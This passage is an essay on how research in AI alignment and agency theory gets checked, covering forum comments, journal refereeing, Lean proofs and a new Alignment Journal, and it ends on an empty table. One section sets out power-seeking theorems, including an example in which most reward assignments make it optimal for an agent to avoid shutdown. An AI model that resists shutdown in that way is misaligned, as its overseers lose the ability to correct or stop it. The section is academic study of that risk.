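This defence worried a critic of MIRI, who wrote that if experts could not appreciate the research without long conversations with the researchers, MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and lost. The poor reviews were probably fair to the individual papers but too pessimistic about what they would lead to, which journal referees are not usually asked to predict.

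Soares addressed why such work rarely comes out of universities. MIRI looked for problems that established methods did not suit, hoping that some would prove easy once anybody tried. He thought a nonprofit should do this partly because the problems were "often an awkward fit for academia". If he was right, choosing problems this way made referees hard to find as well as making MIRI's research distinctive. Open Philanthropy managed to recruit only one outside reviewer for the theorem-proving paper.

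### Why a philosophy journal rejected functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a new account of rational choice in *Functional Decision Theory*. For each answer its decision procedure could give, an agent that follows the theory considers what would happen if the procedure gave that answer wherever anyone ran or predicted it. In Newcomb's problem the agent takes only one box, since the predictor will probably have foreseen this choice and filled that box. An agent that follows the better-known causal decision theory takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what they contain.

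Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that he recommended resubmission after major revisions, but the authors had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives "insane" advice. He says that if a blackmailer can ruin you and wants only $1, you should obviously pay, but the theory recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. He says he did not reject the paper for this reason, since the papers he reads in journals rarely convince him either. He asks that a paper make a significant point, write it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. He thinks this paper met only the first condition.

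Two of his objections are close to mathematics. To evaluate an option it will not take, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give, which is like supposing that 7 is even. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from such a false statement, so it would follow that the box is both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares had said they did not know how to handle such suppositions, and treated this as the main open problem.

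The second objection is to the claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives causal decision theory from basic constraints on preferences, could easily be adapted to functional decision theory. Joyce's theorem assumes that an act is certain under the supposition that the agent performs it. But under the supposition that functional decision theory recommends refusing blackmail, the blackmailer would probably not have made the threat, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. The supposition makes the act less likely, which violates one of the theorem's first conditions. Noticing this required knowing Joyce's book well, and part of a journal editor's job is to find a reviewer who does.

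Schwarz also named two earlier proposals that closely resemble the theory, one by Justin Fisher and one by David Gauthier, neither of which the paper cited. In this case, the academic complaint about ignoring prior literature was specific and easy to check.

He denied that the editors had rejected the authors for being outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so rejection is normal for professors too, and he thought the paper could have succeeded after a few more rounds of major revisions. He is only one referee, and he opposes the theory, but a later publication supports his account. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published another defence of functional decision theory, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

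A journal's acceptance of a paper does not mean that the profession accepts its theory. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people around LessWrong have long taken the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists have mostly not discussed it in public. The only exception it cites is a post by Schwarz. Others could use his referee report only because he broke with his usual practice and published it. Readers argued with him in the comments. One claimed that the cases where functional decision theory does badly are logically impossible, because a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed an agent that follows the theory. Schwarz replied that his predictors were very reliable but not perfect, so the cases could arise.

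### How the power-seeking theorems changed on the way to NeurIPS

Alex Turner's work on power-seeking went from a forum post in 2019 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2021. The original title said that agents with many different goals would "provably" seek power. Within weeks, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed that the theorems did not establish this.

Turner explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, using an example from Shah. Suppose you can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. You can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. It therefore gives you more power, in Turner's sense of being able to achieve a wider range of goals. If the value of each career is a random number between 0 and 1, the best one available is worth 0.75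 on average from trade school and only 0.67 from college. But each career is equally likely to be the best, so two times out of three it is best to go straight to college, even though that gives you less power.

One of the theorems was also partly circular. Turner had divided a state's power among the agent's possible courses of action, giving each more weight the more often it was optimal. He then used a course's share of the power to bound how often it was optimal, but nobody could calculate that share without already knowing how often the course was optimal. He knew of no error in the proofs, but he softened the language of the post, and "provably" in the title eventually became "often".

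More changes followed over the next year. Andrew Critch asked what was converging in "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea that different goals lead to similar behaviour, and Turner tried a different term. An early version of the paper said a theorem showed that farsighted agents would usually acquire resources. In a later version, this was only a conjecture. The critic who pointed out the difference warned people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, even if a leading conference accepted it.

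*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most goals. For example, suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on because that is the only way to reach the highest reward, even though the agent does not value survival for itself.

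Shah and Critch, who had both criticised the earlier versions, were among the paper's five authors. The forum therefore provided two of the people who put the work into publishable form, as well as comments. The process took about two years.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the original post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but considered the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe agents that perfectly maximise a reward function, and he had come to think this a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in AI training. He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions about alignment unless they already understood this.

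Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had by then published a sequel at the same conference that covered other ways of making decisions, from random choice to learning from experience. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since examined how much these results contribute to the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. Acceptance at NeurIPS did not settle whether the theorems are relevant, which was always harder to establish than whether they are true. Turner could put a warning about his change of mind at the top of the forum post, but the conference proceedings still carry the 2021 version.

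## How does forum checking compare with refereeing and machine-checked proof?

Most journal referees don't read every line of a proof. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove write in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010) that a referee's report should ideally answer three questions that go back to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood: is the result new, is it correct, and is it surprising? Journals seldom give referees any other instructions besides a deadline.

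Geist and his co-authors sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals in 2009, and 13 replied. Six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought checking some of them was enough. One of the six added that in practice they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness.

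That is a tiny sample, but Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, reported something similar from 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors. Many of them said that reading a paper line by line is a poor way to check whether it is correct. A referee who has worked on the problem knows where earlier attempts got stuck and goes straight to that point. One would open a 70-page paper at page 37 for this reason. Referees also slow down where a result looks too strong for its methods, and skip steps that seem plausible. They spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, although one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Most journals use a single referee, because editors think it wasteful for two people to do so much work.

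### What a referee adds

Referees rarely find an error that destroys a result. More often, they ask the author to explain a step they cannot follow. While Nick Katz was refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he often emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

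A reader on the Forum can ask the same kind of question as a referee, but nobody there can insist on an answer. One reader was suspicious of the natural-latents lemma early on. A referee with the same suspicion could have delayed publication until the authors justified the doubtful step.

Referees can be people the author knows. Some editors ask authors to name someone who has already read the proof carefully, because mathematicians consider correctness nearly objective and trust a colleague to judge it, though not to judge the paper's importance. By this standard, there is nothing wrong with Vanessa Kosoy's spouse checking her drafts for errors. But a journal's editor would have a report of what the reader checked, which readers of a post usually don't have.

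The editors in the 2009 survey gave referees about 14 weeks on average for a 20-page paper. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports that the Society's *Journal* now takes 265 days from submission to acceptance, down from 321 in 2023. The median wait for a first decision is 38 days at the *Journal* and 29 at the *Bulletin*, though these figures presumably include many quick rejections. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the natural-latents proof about two months after it appeared, when a journal would probably still have been waiting for the referee's report.

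Mathematicians find most of the remaining errors after publication, when somebody tries to use a theorem or prove it another way. Gillen and Harwood also found theirs while trying to improve a result. Journals and the Forum therefore both rely on later readers who work with the results, but refereeing adds one fairly careful reading before publication. Greiffenhagen's interviewees valued refereeing for adding "a bit of certainty", and almost all of them trusted published papers more than preprints. The extra reading probably matters more in agency theory than in a large field, because fewer people will use a given theorem.

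*The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each additional expert who checks a proof makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways. An open forum can attract a group of such experts when a result interests enough people, as the Lean proof about natural latents did, but it can't assign anyone to check other results.

### An error that outlasted its counterexample

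In 1989 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what they believed was a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's connecting two classes of mathematical objects, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper on arXiv arguing that their main result could not be true. Voevodsky (2014) recalls in *Univalent Foundations* that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He continued to believe the theorem until autumn 2013.

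Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson had a counterexample but could not show where the original proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in either paper. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians had enough doubts to stop using the theorem, but nobody challenged Voevodsky or Kapranov. An outsider who found the 1989 paper would not have known about those doubts. Similarly, experts ignored requests from one of Greiffenhagen's editors for an opinion on a paper. The editor learned at a party that they doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake.

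The researchers who proposed the natural-latents lemma accepted a counterexample to it within two weeks, because they could recompute it and knew which step had failed. The public comment thread helped by letting both sides answer each other, but a Forum dispute about something as abstract as Simpson's argument might have lasted much longer.

Voevodsky also found a false lemma in a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the error. He discovered it in 1999–2000, when Pierre Deligne was taking notes at his lectures and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The infra-Bayesian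 proof posts are also technical arguments by trusted authors, and they have had far fewer readers.

### How much depends on the choice of reviewers?

The best measurement of how consistently referees judge papers comes from machine learning rather than mathematics. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran as organisers of NeurIPS 2021, the conference that accepted Turner's power-seeking paper. They picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling either about the other. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 papers remained.

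Both committees accepted 99 of these papers and both rejected 462. The authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on the other 203, or 23% of the total. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected around half of the papers that the other accepted, so a second run of the process would have selected a very different set of papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran a similar experiment with 166 papers in 2014 and got much the same result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) attributes the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments.

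Many of the 203 disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate fell to 16% when the organisers counted a decision as an agreement if a committee had marked it borderline. But in some cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted had a flaw the organisers considered fatal, so the organisers rejected them. Some authors also distorted the comparison by writing detailed replies only to the committee that seemed more favourable.

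These figures do not apply directly to mathematics journals, because NeurIPS reviewers work to a conference timetable and choose among thousands of papers, many of which have no theorems. There is also some evidence that reviewers of mathematics agree more often. Geist and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, compared with an average of 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences. However, reviewers can agree without checking anything, for instance because they all trust a famous author.

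### What Lean settles

Lean's kernel checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how plausible the step looks or who wrote it. Lean would have rejected the August 2025 proof about natural latents at the step that treated an approximation as accurate. It would also have rejected the proof in MIRI's 2016 paper at the step that applied a bound for fixed numbers to a random one.

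Voevodsky turned to proof checkers because of his own errors, and by 2014 he was using one for his everyday mathematics. He said that besides a formal language, mathematicians need a way to understand what its sentences mean and a way to express their ideas in it.

KL divergence shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Lean's main mathematical library gives every expression some value, so it defines any number divided by 0 as 0, and the logarithm of 0 as 0 too. Suppose an author types in the usual formula for KL divergence and applies it to $P=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $Q=(1,0)$. The true divergence is infinite, because $Q$ rules out something that happens half the time under $P$. With Lean's conventions the formula gives

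$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{0}=-\tfrac12\ln 2+0\approx-0.35.$$

An author could then prove that a divergence is small when it is really infinite. The kernel would accept the proof because it is valid for the formula in the file. Someone who knows what KL divergence is for has to read the definition and notice that it needs a separate rule for this case.

Even a correct translation does not show that a theorem supports the claims people make for it. Lean could verify Conant and Ashby's theorem, and their title would still be misleading. It could also verify every theorem about coherent preferences that AI safety writers cited, and Thornley's objection would be unaffected. Errors about what a theorem supports have lasted much longer in agency theory than the false lemma about natural latents did. Most of the people who exposed them did so on the Forum or on blogs.

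Formal proof used to be too laborious for most authors. De Toffoli (2024), in *Proofs for a Price*, saw proof assistants as a possible remedy for human fallibility, but noted that it was hard to feed a mathematical argument to a computer. AI models now do much of the work of formalizing proofs, as Lorell's month-long project on natural latents showed. People still have to understand the result. After OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with several leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that she probably understood it as well as anyone did, and advertised a two-hour technical talk she would give explaining it.

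### When proofs become cheap

Traditional reviewing depends on proofs being hard to produce. An author who has spent a year on a theorem usually understands it, and can submit only a limited number. AI has removed this limit. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that people can now generate papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

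The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's public list has 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members handled each paper, each member would have about 50.

STOC's *Call for Papers* sets out the new rules, which the organisers regard as experiments. Nobody may author more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly on arXiv and disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also send the committee a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

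STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one human author to appear on screen and present the ideas behind the proofs. The video must not be used to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the merits of the mathematics. Lorell had not studied his Lean proof closely, so he might have had trouble making such a video about it.

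STOC has become more like the Forum by naming authors and making submissions public. However, LessWrong only asks authors to label AI text, which is much easier than giving a talk. STOC also still assigns people to evaluate each submission. Its five-paper limit restrains prolific authors but not the number of new authors, which may be why total submissions exceeded the committee's forecast. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rules improve the selection.

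FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is reconsidering its purpose. In *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask whether selecting and archiving the best work should remain a priority.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI has also made checking easier. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini optimised for mathematical rigour, so they could fix technical mistakes before the deadline (STOC's *Experimental Program* describes the trial).

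The largest test of AI reviewing so far took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. A survey of reviewing tools by the team behind the new Alignment journal summarises the results. Each of 22,977 submissions received one labelled AI review, which cost less than $1 per paper and gave no score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially detecting technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that humans would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews were weakest at judging novelty and significance, and sometimes misread the paper.

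These ratings are opinions, not counts of confirmed errors, and few of the papers resembled a long proof in agency theory. The team also knew of no independent, systematic comparison of the commercial reviewing services with one another or with human reviewers. The results are still encouraging for the Forum, because AI reviewers seem strongest on the details that Rohin Shah thought its commenters neglected. Running all the infra-Bayesian proof posts through such a tool would cost very little, but someone who understood the theory would have to separate the real errors from the misreadings.

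AI might also help settle disputes. In a 2025 proposal described in the Alignment journal's survey, Allen-Zhu and Xu suggest that authors and reviewers argue their cases before an AI arbitrator, because they think judging an argument between two sides is easier than writing a review. They tested the idea on a single rejected conference paper. A more useful test would be whether an arbitrator could have settled the disagreement between Simpson and Voevodsky, in which each had a plausible argument and neither could find the other's mistake.

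### The five tasks compared

The scores below are for typical work in agency theory. The forum column covers comments only, leaving out votes and curation.

| Task | Forum comments | Journal refereeing | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking correctness | Uneven: readers broke the natural-latents lemma, but seven infra-Bayesian proof posts have no comments | Fair: one person usually reads the key steps closely and takes others on trust | Excellent for the steps of a proof; no help with whether the definitions fit |
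| Improving the text | Fair: replies can come within hours, but authors may ignore them | Good: referees ask for missing steps and earlier work, and editors can insist | Poor: the author must fill every gap, but the result may be unreadable |
| Selecting what to read | Poor: comments mostly reach people who have already opened the post | Fair: experts judge importance, but the NeurIPS committees often disagreed | None: Lean accepts trivial and important theorems alike |
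| Certifying for outsiders | Poor: *AI Safety for Everyone* excluded the Forum altogether | Good: mathematicians trust published papers more, and some journals refuse papers that rely on unpublished results | Good for the formal statement, once someone has confirmed what it means |
| Keeping a stable record | Poor: authors can edit posts, and corrections may stay in the comments | Good at preserving papers, poor at flagging errors, as Voevodsky's 1989 paper shows | Fair: anyone can rerun the file, but only with compatible versions of Lean and its library |

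## What do the new proceedings and the Alignment Journal add?

The organisers of the ILIAD conference, which first met in Berkeley in August 2024, wanted to combine a forum's speed with a journal's assigned expert reviewers. They have run two rounds of conference proceedings, and that experience led to a permanent journal.

### Random reviewers

About 120 people came to the first ILIAD conference. The organisers had been warned several times that publishing proceedings would be an enormous amount of work. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the first issue, with nine workshop papers, appeared more than eight months after the conference. The organisers called the delay silly and said future issues should take two months at most.

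Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random. This gave every paper some readers, which isn't guaranteed on the Forum, but they often lacked the relevant expertise. A decision theorist might have to assess a paper on neural networks. On the Forum, people choose what to read, so the few who work through a proof usually know the subject. Random assignment is especially bad for subjects like infra-Bayesianism, which very few people can follow.

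The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They had little experience of running reviews, and the proceedings were not their main job. But they were satisfied overall, because they had worried most about getting too few submissions and they received enough good papers.

### Paid reviewers at ODYSSEY

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's worth and limits. With about two and a half reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, reviewing cost roughly $850 a paper, including the abstract.

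They also wanted to save authors some of the dozens of hours it can take to turn a post into a paper. They planned to accept manuscripts in any format, even Microsoft Word, and to typeset only the accepted ones. An author who had already formatted a text for the Forum would have little to do beyond approving the typeset version, and could still publish the work elsewhere. Submissions would be public during review, and anyone who sent the editor an unsolicited review would be eligible for payment.

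By April 2026 the organisers had made the preliminary observation that reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond to authors once the conference was over. This might be a reason to pay for the whole exchange rather than just the report, although the conference deadline could also explain the prompt start. The organisers had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. ODYSSEY therefore provides little evidence that money improves reviews.

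It provides better evidence about reviewer abstracts. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but they saw very little conflict and were very pleased with the results.

### What a reviewer abstract tells readers

Most journals publish only the decision to accept a manuscript, although several experts may spend days reviewing it. ODYSSEY asked its reviewers to write the abstract they would have liked to see before reading the paper, according to instructions reprinted in *An Alignment Journal*. The abstract was to cover strengths, weaknesses and earlier work in 150 to 500 words. Reviewers were to describe any fault so that readers could judge it for themselves, rather than simply call something weak or give an overall verdict.

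One of the published examples is about *Communication & Trust*, a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory acts on the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski asks whether such an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow another theory. In his own abstract, he notes that earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions, and he offers a new approach in which an agent can communicate with itself at other times instead of modifying itself.

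The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the more significant contribution was probably Demski's definition of a "fair" decision problem. A problem is unfair if it penalises an agent for something other than its decisions, such as having the letter q in its code. Herrmann then explained the two main theorems. One shows that, in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The other gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

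More than a third of Herrmann's abstract is caveats. The formalism is dense, and readers who hope for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". Demski assumes that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He also makes no distinction between two copies that see different colours and a single agent that will see only one of the colours. This suits updateless decision theory better than its rivals, so the framework is less useful for deciding between them. Demski's abstract criticises earlier results for their strong assumptions, but Herrmann warns that the new theorems have strong assumptions too.

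A Forum reader would otherwise have to find this in the paper itself or in a long comment thread. Another ODYSSEY reviewer called the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on wide neural networks a fairly straightforward extension of known work, though still useful.

However, Herrmann does not say whether he checked the proofs, and the instructions did not ask him to. One more sentence saying which proofs he had read line by line would be very useful to a researcher who wanted to build on the second theorem. He also co-authored the arXiv version of *Cartesian Frames*, which Demski's formalism draws on, so he was unusually well qualified but not a complete outsider. In such a small field, editors will often have to choose between a reviewer who is close to the work and one who can't follow it.

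### What the Alignment Journal accepts

Riedel and MacKinlay, the managing editors, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. They accept that online work spreads extremely fast, but they think feedback on forums is very uneven and only the most popular work can count on deep expert review.

The cases in agency theory mostly support them, but popularity was not enough either, since nobody commented on the proof posts for infra-Bayesianism. A proof on the Forum seems to get a close reading when somebody wants to use or improve the result, as Gillen and Harwood did with natural latents. An editor who can recruit reviewers does not have to wait for somebody to take that interest.

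The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. They set scholarly policy and hear appeals, and usually recruit another editor to run each review. Seven advisers, including Aaronson and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, have no editorial duties, but one of them may act as an ombudsman for complaints against the editors. Kosoy's place on the board matters most for agency theory, because she can tell who is qualified to referee it. Hadfield-Menell and Van Roy are professors at MIT and Stanford, which may help persuade academics that the journal is serious.

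The editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. Correctness applies to the description of results as well as the proofs, and serious caveats must appear somewhere prominent, such as the abstract. A referee who enforced this rule would have objected to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper on regulators. Insight does not require strict novelty, so a good synthesis or a translation of difficult work can qualify, as Gelb's rewriting of infra-Bayesianism might. To meet the standard for value, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

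The Alignment Journal asks that a paper's main claim matter independently of any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark. This favours theory, and the journal lists agent foundations among the subjects it especially welcomes. It also invites more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the authors can explain the failure. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample would qualify. Most such findings in agency theory are now in comments, where they are hard to find and bring their authors little credit outside the field.

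Authors must first post a preprint on arXiv or one of four other repositories, unless the suitable repository does not allow that type of paper. A Forum post alone does not meet this requirement. An author with an informal post may therefore have to rewrite it before arXiv's moderators will accept it, which brings back some of the work that the ILIAD organisers had tried to remove.

The journal also does not let authors publish the same work in another journal or conference. They may submit a substantial extension of a conference paper, but adding proofs omitted from the conference version does not count as one. In 2025 the ILIAD organisers considered letting authors update articles almost instantly, with the reviewed version kept alongside, and getting new reviews if someone discovered a problem. The Alignment Journal instead treats the published article as permanent. A permanent version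 is easier to cite than a post, but it will need a visible correction if someone later finds an error.

### Who reviews, and what stays private

The mathematician with a theorem about natural latents could submit it to the journal. If an editor thinks it is worth reviewing, the journal lists it on its homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review it. The editor assesses volunteers the same way as other candidates and recruits more reviewers if necessary. *SciPost Physics*, a fairly new journal, has a similar public list.

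Letting reviewers nominate themselves keeps one of the Forum's main advantages, that an interested stranger can come forward. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes self-nomination as potentially the best way to get most of a forum's benefits while keeping the essentials of peer review. The reviewers and the author would have something like a forum discussion, but it would be private, the editor would choose who took part, and a public summary would follow.

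Under the tentative rules in *An Alignment Journal*, reviewers know who the author is but are anonymous to the author. If the journal accepts the paper, it normally reveals the reviewers' names and publishes the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a "review summary". If it rejects the paper, the author may make the discussion public, but the reviewers remain anonymous. They may also post their own comments elsewhere.

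Confidentiality lets reviewers speak honestly and protects junior researchers from retaliation. It also makes lazy reviewing easier and prevents readers from examining a dispute. The managing editors concede that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out who did it.

The rules work less well when a reviewer finds a fatal error. If the mathematician's fourth lemma is false, the editors will reject the paper and publish no summary. The preprint may stay on arXiv, and readers will learn about the error only if she or a reviewer tells them. On the Forum, anyone could read the counterexample to the natural-latents lemma as soon as Gillen and Harwood posted it. If the paper is accepted but she dislikes the summary and can't get the reviewers or editors to change it, she can withdraw the paper, and then neither appears. The editor would try hard to find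 a compromise first, but the harshest summaries are probably the least likely to be published.

Authors and reviewers may use AI freely, but they remain responsible for what they submit. The managing editors are also considering specialised AI reports, which one service sells for $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it did not steer them all towards the same points. Riedel eventually wants to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, though he does not expect to achieve this at first.

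### What would a review pay?

The plan from April 2026 was to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. The managing editors offered one possible formula, with the pay in dollars:

$$\text{pay}=q(100+20p)+100w+300s$$

Here $p$ is the number of pages without appendices, and $w$ is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the summary and 0 if not. For a 20-page paper, two reviewers might earn:

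| Part of the payment | Standard review after three weeks | Excellent review after two weeks, with summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base pay for 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

An excellent review adds $500 here, while finishing a week earlier adds only $100, so the formula pays more for quality than for speed. If the standard review took eight to ten hours, which is typical in mathematics, it would pay $60 to $75 an hour. If it took 20 hours, as long as Gillen and Harwood needed to find the flaw in the natural-latents proof, it would pay $30 an hour.

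The page count causes a bigger problem for agency theory, because authors often put their proofs in appendices, which aren't counted. A reviewer would get the same base pay of $500 for a 20-page paper whether it had no appendix or 60 pages of proofs. Counting all 80 pages would raise the base pay to $1,700. The managing editors foresaw trouble with long appendices and said they could change how they count pages. They were less worried that the formula makes long papers expensive, since editors who don't pay reviewers may waste the reviewers' time on long papers with small results.

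They think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, around three and a half times what ODYSSEY budgeted. For comparison, they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly in salaries. The Alignment Journal now promises to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. Donors fund the journal, and it does not plan to charge authors.

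### Does paying reviewers help?

In a trial discussed on the science blog NeuroDojo (2025), offering reviewers $250 raised the review completion rate by 8%, and reviews arrived a day earlier on average. Quality did not noticeably change, though about a third of the reviews received no quality rating. The Alignment Journal plans to pay more and to reward good reviews, which might work better, but the trial gives little reason to expect a large effect.

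Cost is a common objection. The trial's researchers calculated that a journal with 1,000 submissions a year and three reviewers for each would spend $750,000 a year. A small journal with donors can avoid costs that high for now, but its costs will grow as it receives more submissions.

Another objection is that payment creates conflicts of interest. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review* (2021) argues that this is a particular problem for journals that charge authors to publish, because they would have to pay for reviews of rejected papers, which bring in no income. The Alignment Journal does not have this problem if it charges no fees, but an editor who decides which reviews are excellent might favour friends, and reviewers might suspect that praise pays better than criticism. The ODYSSEY organisers promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike.

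The managing editors raised most of these worries themselves. They added that academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to take charitable money for themselves, and that some government scientists and foreign students are not allowed to accept payment. Those reviewers could choose a charity to receive it, though this would motivate them less. The editors regard payment as an experiment and will change or abandon it if it does harm.

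They intend to judge the experiment by how promptly reviews arrive, whether editors agree about their quality, and how satisfied authors are. None of these measures would show whether paid reviewers catch more mistakes. A more informative measure for mathematical papers would be how many errors reviewers found and authors confirmed, compared with how many readers found later.

### Philosophy and prestige

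Soon after the announcement, a commenter asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy. They argued that most of the key questions about aligning highly capable AI are philosophical, and that useful work on them may be unclear even to its author. They cited some of their own writing on the concept of agency as an example of work that a journal probably couldn't publish but should have some room for.

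Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it. He also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in areas with less objective standards, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He thought separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to get right at the start. But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and he suggested that someone compile a list of philosophical papers it ought to accept.

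The scope published later includes decision theory, moral philosophy, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be shown wrong. Lazar, a philosopher, is one of the senior editors. But editors will reject position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution without sending them to reviewers. These criteria probably admit a paper like Thornley's on coherence theorems but exclude the exploratory writing the commenter had in mind. Agency theory needs both kinds of work, because somebody has to propose a rough definition before anyone can prove theorems about it.

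The managing editors also warned that the journal could become a bottleneck in which researchers chase status. But it has to confer some status, because they want reviewing to help people's careers and publication to mean something to outsiders. They plan to keep the bar for acceptance modest, describe each paper's merits in the summaries, and give awards to the best work. *An Alignment Journal* acknowledges that most of the prestige would then come from editors through "a less transparent and less appealable process". A hiring committee that doesn't know the field may look only at the awards, even though the summaries are more informative.

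They promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responds positively. Riedel was asked what they would do if AI companies offered money in the hope of making a favoured type of research more prestigious. He said such funding would create more bias, and more appearance of bias, than it was worth. He was more open to personal donations from people who work or have worked at those companies, but hoped for a wide range of funders like arXiv's.

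### The first submissions

Riedel had said that submissions would begin in April 2026 at the earliest. The editors were inviting selected authors by about September, and on 22 October MacKinlay and colleagues announced that anyone could submit. The homepage of the Alignment Journal then listed four papers under review and no published ones:

| Paper | Subject | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---:|
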